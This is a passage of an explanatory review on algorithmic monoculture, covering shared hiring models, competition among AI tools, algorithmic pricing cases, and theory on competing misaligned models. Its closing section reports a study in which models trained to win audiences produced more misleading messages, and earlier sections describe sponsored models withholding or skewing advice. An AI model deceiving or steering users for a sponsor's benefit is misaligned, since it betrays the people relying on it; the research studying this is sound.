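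Post-training also made the models' choices depend more on qualifications. The match between the vacancy and a candidate's job title, degree and skills explained 9.3% of the variation in choices before post-training and 16.5% after it. The match measures similarity of wording, so this doesn't show that the chosen candidates would do the job better. With the effects of race, gender and age averaged out, the correlation between two models' choices rose by 0.38. Most of the extra exclusion therefore seems to come from models agreeing about who is better qualified.

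The rise in exclusion also appeared with other cut-offs, as long as more than half of the models had to agree. Its size depended heavily on the question. When the models rated one candidate at a time from 1 to 10, exclusion in every demographic group went from below 1% before post-training to between 47% and 55% afterwards. The 17.3% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people real firms would exclude.

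The results would also mean something different if the number of jobs were fixed. In each of these tests, one of the two candidates gets the interview both before and after post-training, so post-training gave more interviews to the same people without reducing the total. If ten firms all prefer one candidate, she can still take only one job, and the other nine firms have to reconsider the people they passed over.

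### When each firm has one job to fill

Kim and colleagues also tested this. In their second set of markets, 30 firms each hire one person from 60 applicants, and nobody can take more than one job, so half of the applicants go without a job whichever models the firms use. The researchers ran 1,500 simulated markets for each way of assigning models to firms.

To compare the quality of hires, the researchers used the 30 applicants and 15 jobs they had rated themselves. Among the markets with language models, hires were worst when every firm used the same randomly chosen model. Firms did better when each drew its own model at random. The models were no more accurate on average, so the improvement came from firms using different models.

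But the best hires came from firms that used the latest model from each of the five companies. These models were more accurate than randomly chosen ones. Ratings from Amazon's Nova Pro, for example, had a correlation of 0.73 with the researchers' own, compared with 0.46 for the small Mistral 7B. The latest models' errors were also more alike, which would lead to worse hires under a simple theory of monoculture, but accuracy mattered more in this experiment. The result is compatible with Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem, since in their examples a shared algorithm does harm only when it is slightly better than the judgment it replaces.

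Kim and colleagues tested firms that all share a randomly chosen model, but not firms that all share the best one, which is a stronger arrangement. Their results therefore don't show whether firms using five good models would hire better people than firms that all use the best single model.

Applicants who found jobs got the ones they ranked highest when all firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg predict, although these markets were the worst for firms. Applicants did worst when firms ranked them at random, and mixtures of models fell in between. Applicants' preferences among firms were random in these markets. When Llama 3.1 405B set the preferences instead, more applicants wanted the same jobs and they usually got jobs lower on their lists, but one shared model was still best for them.

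Applying widely also helped less when firms shared one model. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

### A bias that most models share

A bias that most firms share can still harm people when the number of jobs is fixed. If every firm's model marks down older applicants, more of the jobs go to younger people.

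Bone and colleagues found that post-training increased the models' bias against older candidates. They compared versions of the same candidate whose graduation years implied an age between 45 and 58 ("older") or between 22 and 35 ("younger"). Before post-training, the models chose the older version about 2 percentage points less often than the younger one, and afterwards the gap was nearly 6 points. It widened in eight of the ten models, and in IBM's Granite 4 it went from nothing to 10 points. Systemic exclusion after post-training was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

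The models tended to favor Black and female candidates slightly. Post-training strengthened this tendency on average, but one or two unusual models accounted for most of the increase.

The bias against older candidates may come from the same training that improves the use of qualifications. The developers of Olmo, one of the ten models, published versions of it from several stages of post-training. During *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example answers, Olmo's bias against older candidates doubled from 5 to 10 points. Its attention to qualifications also increased most during this stage. Later stages hardly changed the age bias. This evidence comes from a single model, but it suggests that developers could introduce a bias while making a model more useful, and that testing only its ability to pick qualified people wouldn't reveal the bias.

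Bone and colleagues contrast this with an earlier field study of large American employers, in which discrimination against Black applicants varied widely from firm to firm. An applicant who faced bias at one firm might therefore not face it at the next. After post-training, all ten models disadvantaged older candidates, but by amounts ranging from about 1 to 13 points, so an older applicant's chances would still depend on which model a firm used.

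### When a less accurate model wins

In hiring, firms use models to choose among people who already exist. Writers, designers and marketers use them to make something new, and they earn less if their rivals make the same thing. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, asks which models such producers would choose. (He also wrote the theorem about hiring with Kleinberg.)

In his model, each producer uses an AI tool to make one item. If several producers make the same type of item, each earns less from it. In the simplest version, they share its value equally. Each tool has a fixed ranking of types, from most to least likely. Producers can make a tool's output more or less varied, but they can't make it produce a lower-ranked type more often than a higher-ranked one.

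Suppose two sellers of stock pictures can each make a picture of a cat, which is worth $3, or of a dog, which is worth $2. A lone seller would always make the cat. If both sellers do so, each earns $1.50 and nobody serves the customers who want a dog. In the equilibrium where both sellers behave alike, each makes the cat 80% of the time. The cat then earns a seller 0.2 × $3 + 0.8 × $1.50 = $1.80 on average, and the dog earns the same, 0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $1 = $1.80.

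The two sellers together earn $3.60. If both made the cat only 60% of the time, they would together earn $3.80, but then either could earn more by making more cats. Raghavan proves that this pattern is general. Adding competitors or penalizing duplicates more heavily increases variety, but the market still has less variety than would maximize total welfare. Equilibrium welfare is always at least half the maximum.

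The example also shows why a second tool can be valuable even if it is worse. Suppose the new tool puts the dog first, so it can produce the cat at most half the time. A lone seller would earn at most $2.50 with it, and so would stay with the old tool. But if two sellers use one tool each, one can always make the cat and the other can always make the dog. They earn $5 in total, and neither gains by switching. Raghavan proves that the tool that is better for a lone user can end up with the smaller share of a competitive market. When there are many producers, only a tool with a perfect ranking is safe against every rival.

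He tested the theory on Scattergories, a word game in which players name, for instance, a fish that begins with S. In the original game, an answer scores only if nobody else gives it, but in his main experiments, players who gave the same answer shared the point. Up to 15 simulated players used small open language models and could set the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are. The players faced 25 combinations of letter and category, and a separate model judged whether their answers were valid.

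At the lowest temperature, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68%, so a lone player should use Llama. But two players who both gave Llama's most likely answer would average 0.46 points each. If one of them switched to Phi's most likely answer and it never matched Llama's, that player would average 0.68. In practice, the answers sometimes match, and players using Llama can raise the temperature to avoid giving the same answer. Even so, in the equilibria Raghavan computed, most players chose Phi once there were enough players.

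Phi won because its other answers were better. At a higher temperature, both models gave more varied answers, but Llama's additional answers were largely wrong. Phi had a wider range of valid answers. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive post-training may have concentrated its good answers on one favorite, but he didn't test this. He also warns against drawing general conclusions about these models from a single game.

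A less accurate model can therefore win if producers lose by duplicating each other, there are enough producers, and the model's unusual answers are good. The competing models can come from the same company. Llama 3.2, which is smaller and weaker than Llama 3.1, also kept some users when the two competed.

An experiment with image generators had the same result. Each simulated producer used one of four generators to draw an app icon from a description, and the customer chose the picture closest to the real icon. CogView4 came closest on average, but the other three generators also gained users as the number of producers grew. Customers got pictures almost as close to the real icon as they would have with the best possible assignment of generators to producers.

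### Whether models can avoid each other's choices

In the word game, Raghavan's software computed the best temperature for each player. An AI agent acting for a firm might have to recognise for itself that it should act differently from its rivals. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this.

Sixteen models and 301 people did 12 open tasks, such as naming a city or a color. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others also had to match an unseen partner's answer or differ from it. The people could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' instructions only mentioned a reward. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

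| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the incentive, and copies of a model gave the same answer less than half as often when they had to differ as when any valid answer would do. But when they had to differ, they still matched each other almost seven times as often as people did. Using two different models removed most of this gap. The results also varied by model. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time when they had to differ, while two copies of Gemma 3 agreed 93% of the time, no less often than when they had no reason to differ.

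The models' written reasoning often included the strategy of choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason in the same way can arrive at the same obscure answer. The models could also produce many different answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had 14 of them list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, two copies agreed 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the same models in the main experiment. Raising the temperature also reduced agreement, though people still did better. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only 2 percentage points.

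Giving copies of a model different instructions may not make their answers differ much either. Raghavan tried 11 prompts for the word game, some of which asked for creative answers that nobody else would think of. Switching prompts changed the ranking of answers much less than switching models did.

Ballestero and colleagues give an example of how this could hurt employers. Two firms each have jobs for a quarter of the applicants, and half of all applicants are highly productive. Each firm's AI agent can concentrate on applicants' CVs or on their letters, which are equally informative. If one agent concentrates on the CVs and the other on the letters, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 69% if both concentrate on the same documents. To get the better result, the agents would have to choose different documents without talking to each other, as in the experiment.

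### When everyone picks the same supplier

A firm that makes the same choice as everyone else usually finds out, because the supplier is fully booked or raises its price. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates these reactions. In the simulation, 50 AI agents each sent one truckload of goods a day for 30 days, choosing from 20 carriers. Each agent ranked its three preferred carriers, and the first with enough room took the load. Carriers with too much demand raised their prices. The agents had different priorities, such as low cost or reliability.

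In the standard version, with agents based on a small GPT model, the three most popular carriers received 79% of first choices on the first day. Agents based on Claude and Gemini models had the same favorite when they faced the same carriers.

The concentration then fell. By the end of the month, the top three's share of recent first choices had settled at 42%, compared with 18% if the agents had chosen at random. In one run, the favorite's share dropped from 74% to about 12%. Agents that couldn't get their favorite tried other carriers, including new ones without customer ratings. Slower price changes delayed the favorite's decline but hardly changed its final share, so Ezaki and colleagues conclude that limited capacity spread the demand and that prices affected how fast this happened. As demand spread, the average price shippers paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units, and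 their surplus halved.

The market did not always correct itself so well. Over ten runs, the top three carriers' final share ranged from about a third to about two thirds, depending mostly on which carriers were in the market. Trying a new carrier was also safer than in real life, because a carrier's reliability affected only its ratings, not whether the goods arrived.

With GPT agents, the number of carriers the platform showed each agent also mattered. The final share of the top three stayed at or below 31% when each agent saw a random selection of up to ten carriers, but reached 43% when every agent saw all 20. Longer lists make it more likely that all agents see the same favorite. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share for Claude agents stayed between 25% and 31% however many carriers they saw.

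Ezaki and colleagues also tested remedies. Mixing agents from the three companies reduced the top three's share from 46% to 41% on average, a difference that could be due to chance with so few runs. Showing agents how much room each carrier had left reduced it to 29%. This prevented most of the first day's pile-up, since agents could see that the favorite was filling up and choose another carrier. It also more than doubled the shippers' surplus and raised the combined surplus of shippers and carriers by about a fifth, because fewer loads went undelivered. Baek and colleagues recommend a similar disclosure for hiring platforms.

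## Evidence from systems in use

A decisive field study would measure the accuracy of competing providers' models and the welfare of users before and after the models improved, and compare the results with a similar market where the models stayed the same. The closest studies each lack at least one of these parts. Some measure accuracy but not how users fared, and others have price data but no measure of accuracy.

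### Commercial prediction services

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial services as they improved. They used an audit that ran the same eleven datasets through the services every year from 2020 to 2022. The services recognised emotions in photographs of faces, recognised spoken commands, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. Each task had three competing services, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

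The share of cases that all three services got wrong ranged from 0.2% to 18.1%, depending on the dataset. The table shows four of the eleven datasets. Its last column is the product of the three services' error rates.

| Dataset | Task | Best service wrong | All three wrong | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW | Emotions in faces | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| DIGIT | Spoken commands | 21.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
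| WAIMAI | Positive or negative text | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| AMNIST | Spoken commands | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.001% |

Users still gain from having a choice. On WAIMAI, a set of 12,000 reviews, a user who could always recognise the right answer would miss it 6.5% of the time with three services to choose from, compared with 11% with only the best one. The gain would be far larger if the services' errors were independent.

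As with language models, hard cases explain some of the overlap in errors. In one set of faces, ten people labeled each picture, and the services failed together more often on pictures the labelers disagreed about. But all three services also failed on some pictures that nearly all the labelers agreed on. Difficulty alone would explain the overlap only if about a quarter of all cases produced errors at roughly 3.5 times the overall rate.

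Toups and colleagues then looked at every service whose accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, both rivals got 27% of the cases that a service could have corrected wrong, but only 10% of the cases that it newly got right. For example, Amazon's error rate on WAIMAI fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, or about 300 fewer errors. It newly got 78 reviews right that Baidu and Google both got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that they both got wrong.

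A business that used only Amazon's service therefore benefited, while a user who could compare all three and recognise the right answer gained nothing. The theory of competing providers describes a greater harm, in which better models make joint failures more common. Toups and colleagues found that improvements did little to reduce joint failures, which is partly expected if those cases are the hardest to get right. The audit used standard test data, so it doesn't show which service real customers chose or how much a wrong answer harmed them.

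The study also compared two models with two dermatologists in judging whether the skin lesions in 656 images were malignant. The dermatologists' results coincided even more than the models' did, so replacing people with models doesn't always reduce variety. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

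### Petrol stations in Germany

Prices are a more direct measure of how customers fare. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines software for setting petrol prices that became widely available in Germany in 2017. German stations have to disclose their prices, but not whether they use such software, so the researchers inferred this from each station's behaviour.

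Two of them, Clark and Ershov, explain the method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), an article with the same main title. They looked for sudden changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as using the software if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in summer 2017.

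Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect demand to grow. The researchers therefore relied on differences in whether brands' headquarters supported the software, since that support makes stations more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to their local market. By this method, adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, by about 15%. If the margin was 10 cents a litre before adoption, drivers would pay 1.5 cents more per litre.

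Margins rose only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without rivals. The pattern could still have a benign explanation, since better prediction of rivals' prices would also help only stations that have rivals. But stations in markets where everyone adopted also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, and no more likely to match a price rise. Stations have little reason to cut prices if they expect their rivals to match every cut.

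The study shows how margins changed after stations adopted the software in a market with several sellers. It doesn't measure how accurately the software, or the managers before it, made predictions. Assad and colleagues also didn't know which product each station used, so they couldn't tell whether margins rose because rivals used the same algorithm or different ones that all reacted quickly.

### Apartment rents in the United States

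Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, know which software landlords used. They used archived websites, press releases and social media to find out when property managers adopted it, and combined these dates with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the 37,216 buildings in their data used pricing software. Nearly all of these used either RealPage's YieldStar or LRO, a rival product that RealPage bought from the Rainmaker Group in December 2017. After the purchase, over 95% of landlords with pricing software were RealPage customers.

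Such software could raise rents in two ways. It could help each landlord follow the market more closely, which would raise rents when demand is strong. Or it could recommend the rents that maximise the combined profits of all its users. If one building raises its rent, many tenants will move to the building across the street, but if both buildings raise their rents, fewer tenants will leave either. Calder-Wang and Kim call this second pattern of prices "algorithmic coordination", whether or not anyone agreed to it. The two explanations lead to different predictions about landlords who use the software.

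| | If it follows the market better | If it coordinates rents | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a recession, compared with other landlords | Lower rents, fewer empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Lower rents, fewer empty apartments |
| In a recovery, compared with other landlords | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments |
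| Where more neighbors use the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents, more empty apartments | Higher rents, more empty apartments |

The results for the recession of 2008–2010 are good evidence that the software made rents more responsive, and tenants in those buildings benefited at the time. The results for the recovery of 2014–2016 don't show which of the two explanations is right. The pattern across neighborhoods suggests coordination, but it could also arise if landlords' costs rose more where the software was common.

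To separate these possibilities, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters in ten cities choose apartments. They then calculated the rents landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Before RealPage bought LRO, the joint-profit calculation fitted actual rents better for users of each product. They found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. This suggests that sharing one product, as in a monoculture, had an effect that using pricing software alone did not.

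The difference between the two sets of calculated rents averaged $25 a month per apartment in 2019. Across the 4.2 million apartments where the software is used, this comes to $1.26 billion a year, although the paper puts the total at about $1.5 billion.

This is the most careful attempt to distinguish better prediction from coordination, but the test only shows which of two models of landlords' behavior fits better, and both could be wrong. The researchers had no access to the algorithms. The $25 estimate leaves out what tenants gained or lost from more responsive rents, so it isn't the software's overall effect on them. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates only the cost of coordination. It uses Calder-Wang and Kim's estimates of demand, so it isn't independent confirmation.

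A third possibility is that pooling data changes rents by giving landlords more information about demand, even if each landlord still pursues only its own profit. In the theory of discount pricing, for instance, consumers lose when sellers' predictions become more alike, even if the sellers have no agreement. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) have drafted a method for distinguishing rents that better information could explain from rents that would require landlords to punish one another for charging less.

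### The cases against RealPage

In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage for helping landlords share confidential data and align their rents. That case and most of the related ones ended in settlements, so the courts have not decided how much the software raised rents.

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms of the judgment. With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use rival landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Models trained on such data may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all. A monitor will check compliance for three years. A later Justice Department filing treats the judgment as in force.

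These limits probably make the software's predictions less accurate. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), about a proposed settlement with the landlord Willow Bridge, justifies such limits on the grounds that landlords who can't see one another's confidential data are more likely to act independently and compete on rent. In effect, the Department assumes that tenants will gain more from competition than they lose from worse predictions. Nobody has yet published a measurement of rents after the RealPage settlement that would test this assumption.

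Renters also sued RealPage and about 50 landlords, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The court had earlier declined to treat the landlords' conduct as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because the landlords had started using the software at different times, did not communicate directly, and had not handed all their pricing decisions to it (*Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law*, 2026). At a trial, the renters would therefore have had to show that the arrangement harmed competition. Because they settled, no court will evaluate that evidence in their case.

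Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia may still seek fines and court orders, but not compensation for residents covered by the renters' settlements. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District's case.

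### Whether people follow the scores

Landlords reportedly accept 80–90% of RealPage's recommendations. In other settings, people may rely less on an algorithm. Sharing one will then do less to make their decisions alike, and making it more accurate will do less to improve those decisions.

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this at a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate but were trained on slightly different sets of past applications, and they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

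When the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. This difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance, since its standard error is 0.33. Larger disagreements between the models had no consistent effect either. So the officers do not seem to have followed the scores closely.

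However, the experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and an increase of 1.1 points would raise a 4% chance of admission by more than a quarter. In 45% of the disagreements, the two scores were only one step apart.

The study also bears only indirectly on herding. The officers always saw a score, and only its source varied. Both models had learned from the same university's past decisions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.75. If seeing any such score drew officers toward the kind of applicant the university used to admit, both groups would show the effect and the comparison would miss it. To detect herding, researchers would need to compare a group of universities that share a model with groups that use different models or none, and count the applicants in each group whom every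 university rejected.

A score's effect also depends on how an institution uses it. These officers read the whole application, and no score eliminated anybody. An employer that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off doesn't use such judgment. Even when people make the final decision, the evidence on how much scores influence them is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of judges in Virginia, who gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores but used the scores less over time. In an experiment with another risk score, judges' decisions hardly changed.

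### Allegations about hiring software

The best-known dispute about shared hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case in a federal court in California. According to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026), the plaintiff says Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. If he is right, this resembles the systemic exclusion that Creel and Hellman warned about, although other employers may have been willing to hire him.

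The case is still in progress. According to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), the judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the case. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of other applicants.

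Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. That figure shows how far a single vendor can reach, but not how many employers rank applicants in the same way. The company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group. It also says that two different companies built the three features in dispute, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to set them up. If so, two employers that use Workday may judge the same applicant quite differently. Employers with different vendors may also judge applicants similarly if their vendors rely on the same underlying language model.

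To measure concentration in hiring, researchers would need to know how many employers applied the same model with similar settings to the same applicants. The software that landlords use is much better documented. In slides for a February 2026 conference, Calder-Wang and Kim put RealPage's share of the market for this software at more than 80%.

Even a verdict against Workday would not show that better predictions had left applicants worse off. The plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, which either an accurate or an inaccurate tool could cause, even at a single employer.

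### Warnings from financial authorities

Financial authorities worry more about many firms making the same mistake at once than about the people a shared model misjudges in normal times. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and so misprice credit. It also warned that firms trading with similar AI systems might take similar positions and react to a shock in the same way, making it worse. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the largest economies, highlighted the risk of many financial firms depending on a few AI suppliers. It found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked good data.

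These are warnings about what could happen, not measurements of losses.

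## Whether competition makes up for imperfectly aligned models

In the model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, providers want customers but don't care what the customers do with their answers, though real providers may. For example, a drug company could sponsor a medical model that can identify the best drug for a patient but still recommends the company's own. Such a model may be accurate but is poorly *aligned*, meaning that it doesn't serve its user's interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves that someone who can consult several misaligned models can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, if the providers' biases offset one another and she makes good use of their advice.

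### Two advisers with opposite biases

The paper mentions a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies but gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented. Drug A is right for 60 of every 100 patients and drug B for the other 40. The doctor can't tell which patients are which, but each drug's maker offers a model that can. The doctor gets 10 points if a patient receives the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each company gets the same points, plus 15 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug. When a patient needs the rival's drug, a company therefore gets 15 points if the doctor wrongly prescribes its own drug and only 10 if the doctor prescribes the right one.

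If only company A offers a model, it does best to reveal nothing. The doctor then prescribes A to every patient and is right 60% of the time. If only company B offers one, it does best to recommend B for the 40 patients who need it and for 40 of the 60 who don't. That recommendation is right half the time, which is just enough for the doctor to follow it. She prescribes B to 80 patients and A to the other 20, and is again right 60% of the time.

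If both companies offer these models at once, the doctor follows company B's, because company A's gives her no information. Company A then averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 9 points per patient. An honest model would make the doctor right every time and raise company A's average to 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 19 points, so the company switches to one.

No other arrangement in which the doctor makes mistakes can last either. Exactly one company gets the 15 points for each patient, so the companies' points always add up to twice the doctor's plus 15. If she is always right, the total is 35, of which company A gets 19 and company B gets 16. If she makes mistakes, the total is lower, so at least one company gets less than it would if she were always right, and that company would gain by offering an honest model. So in every equilibrium, the doctor prescribes the right drug to every patient.

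Competition can make up for imperfectly aligned models only if the companies respond to each other. The paper gives the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer with opposite biases. If each lawyer ignores the other, the judge's average payoff is 5/3, the same as she would get with no advice. She would get 2 if she knew the truth.

### Market alignment

Let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁, …, Uₖ be the benefits to the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. *Market alignment* holds with error ε if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

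|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. In the doctor's case, weights of one half and a constant of −7.5 points make the error zero. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which only have to exist.

Providers choose their models first. The user then learns how each model behaves and decides how to use it. The paper proves a guarantee for each of three ways of doing so.

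| What the user does | Further condition | What she gets in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults every provider and draws the best conclusion | A perfectly aligned model could show her the best action | At least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |
| Consults every provider, reports her estimates honestly, and usually but not always takes the action that looks best | Her own information adds less once she knows what the providers know | Close to the best possible result, minus 2ε and allowances for her errors |
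| Tests every provider, then uses only the best one | None | At least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |

The proofs use the same reasoning as the doctor example. If the user did much worse than they would with an aligned model, at least one provider would gain by offering that model.

Every provider must therefore be able to offer an aligned model when it pays to do so. That describes a company that withholds good advice, but not a developer that tries to align its model and fails. The paper extends the theory to such failures by treating the AI models themselves as the competitors, each pursuing the slightly wrong aims it acquired in training. If each model's aims miss the user's interests at random and independently, the misses tend to cancel out. Market alignment then holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of models is greater than

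[ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²),

where "states" are the possible sets of facts. With ten actions, ten states, an error of 0.1 and 95% certainty, this comes to 415 models. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula covers the worst case. But it also requires independence, and the errors of existing language models often coincide.

### Testing the condition on real models

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* tested how closely a weighted mix of models' ratings could reproduce a user's ratings. In one test, GPT-4.1 mini played the user, with instructions to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset like an ordinary person with common sense. To create 100 imperfect copies of this user, GPT-4.1 reworded the instructions 100 times, and GPT-4.1 mini rated the scenarios again with each version. Another test used 100 versions of a prompt describing an average film viewer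 to try to match real people's average ratings in the MovieLens dataset.

When the weights had to add up to 1, the best mix had a mean squared error 52% lower than that of the best single version on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. The typical error was therefore about 31% smaller on ETHICS and 46% smaller on MovieLens. A simple average of all 100 versions did worse than the best single version on MovieLens, so the choice of weights matters.

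Rewordings of one prompt are a poor substitute for companies with different interests, and on ETHICS the user and all the "providers" were the same model. The results were similar when the researchers started from six distinct viewpoints, such as a utilitarian's and a lawyer's. They also compared nine language models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 50 randomly chosen people for each of four sets of questions. The best mix of models was consistently closer to a person's answers than the best single model. All these tests measure average error, but the theorems need a limit on the largest error.

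Equilibria were also computed for small markets of up to six providers, in which the user tests all the models and picks one. Even in the worst equilibrium, she did at least as well as the theorem guarantees. Adding a second provider to a market with only one helped her considerably in most cases.

### One model for everybody

A provider usually serves many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can tailor a model to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same one, as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download.

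Market alignment, adapted to this case, requires each provider's benefit to be a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. Each user's interests must also be close to a weighted mix of the parts that concern her. If the providers can personalise, every equilibrium then gives every user nearly as much as a perfectly aligned model that uses only information all the providers share. This is because a provider can win over a badly served user without changing what anybody else sees.

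If everyone must get the same model, the same condition allows equilibria in which nobody learns anything. To illustrate the paper's construction, suppose two mining companies are looking for the one site in 100 that contains ore. A company gets 1 for drilling there, 0 for drilling anywhere else and 0.02 for not drilling. Two providers know the right site. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if company 1 finds the ore and 2/3 if company 2 doesn't drill. Provider 2 has the opposite interests.

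If neither provider reveals anything, a random guess is worth only 0.01, so neither company drills and each provider gets 2/3. If one provider revealed the site, both companies would learn it, and that provider would get only 1/3. Both providers therefore stay silent, and each company gets 0.02 instead of 1.

With personalised models, provider 1 can tell only company 1, and provider 2 can tell only company 2. Each provider gains by doing so, whatever the other does. Both companies then find the ore, and each provider ends up with 1/3, half of what it got when both were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to Thisse and Vives's finding that personalised prices can force firms to compete harder, but their own model has no prices, so it leaves out the risk that a provider uses what it knows about a customer to charge more.

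A single model for everybody also works under a stronger condition. Each provider's benefit must be close to a weighted mix of the users' interests, each user's interests must carry weight with at least one provider, and the providers must be able to reveal everything they know. But a new user can break this guarantee. In one example, a provider tells its only user the truth, and her payoff is 1. A second user then arrives, and the provider benefits if this user does nothing. The provider stops giving out information, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee when a new user arrives.

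The stronger condition is also harder to meet. Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on opinion polls, with groups of Americans of different political views as the users and language models as the providers. The error, ε, was 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. Under that condition, the guarantee for a group also falls by 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight that any provider gives the group. With one provider, 1/λ for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Even at 7, an error of 0.08 would make the guarantee worthless, because 2 × 0.08 × 7 is more than 1, the full range of the benefit scale. Adding one or two providers reduced 1/λ dramatically, because different models covered different groups.

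### Models trained to win an audience

In these theories, competition pushes providers toward honesty. El and Zou (2025) found in *Moloch's Bargain* that training a model to win over an audience can have the opposite effect. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each write competing versions of product descriptions, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the versions, and El and Zou then trained each model on its winning versions. In the runs shown in the table, they also trained each model to predict the audience's comments.

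| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| News posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| News posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

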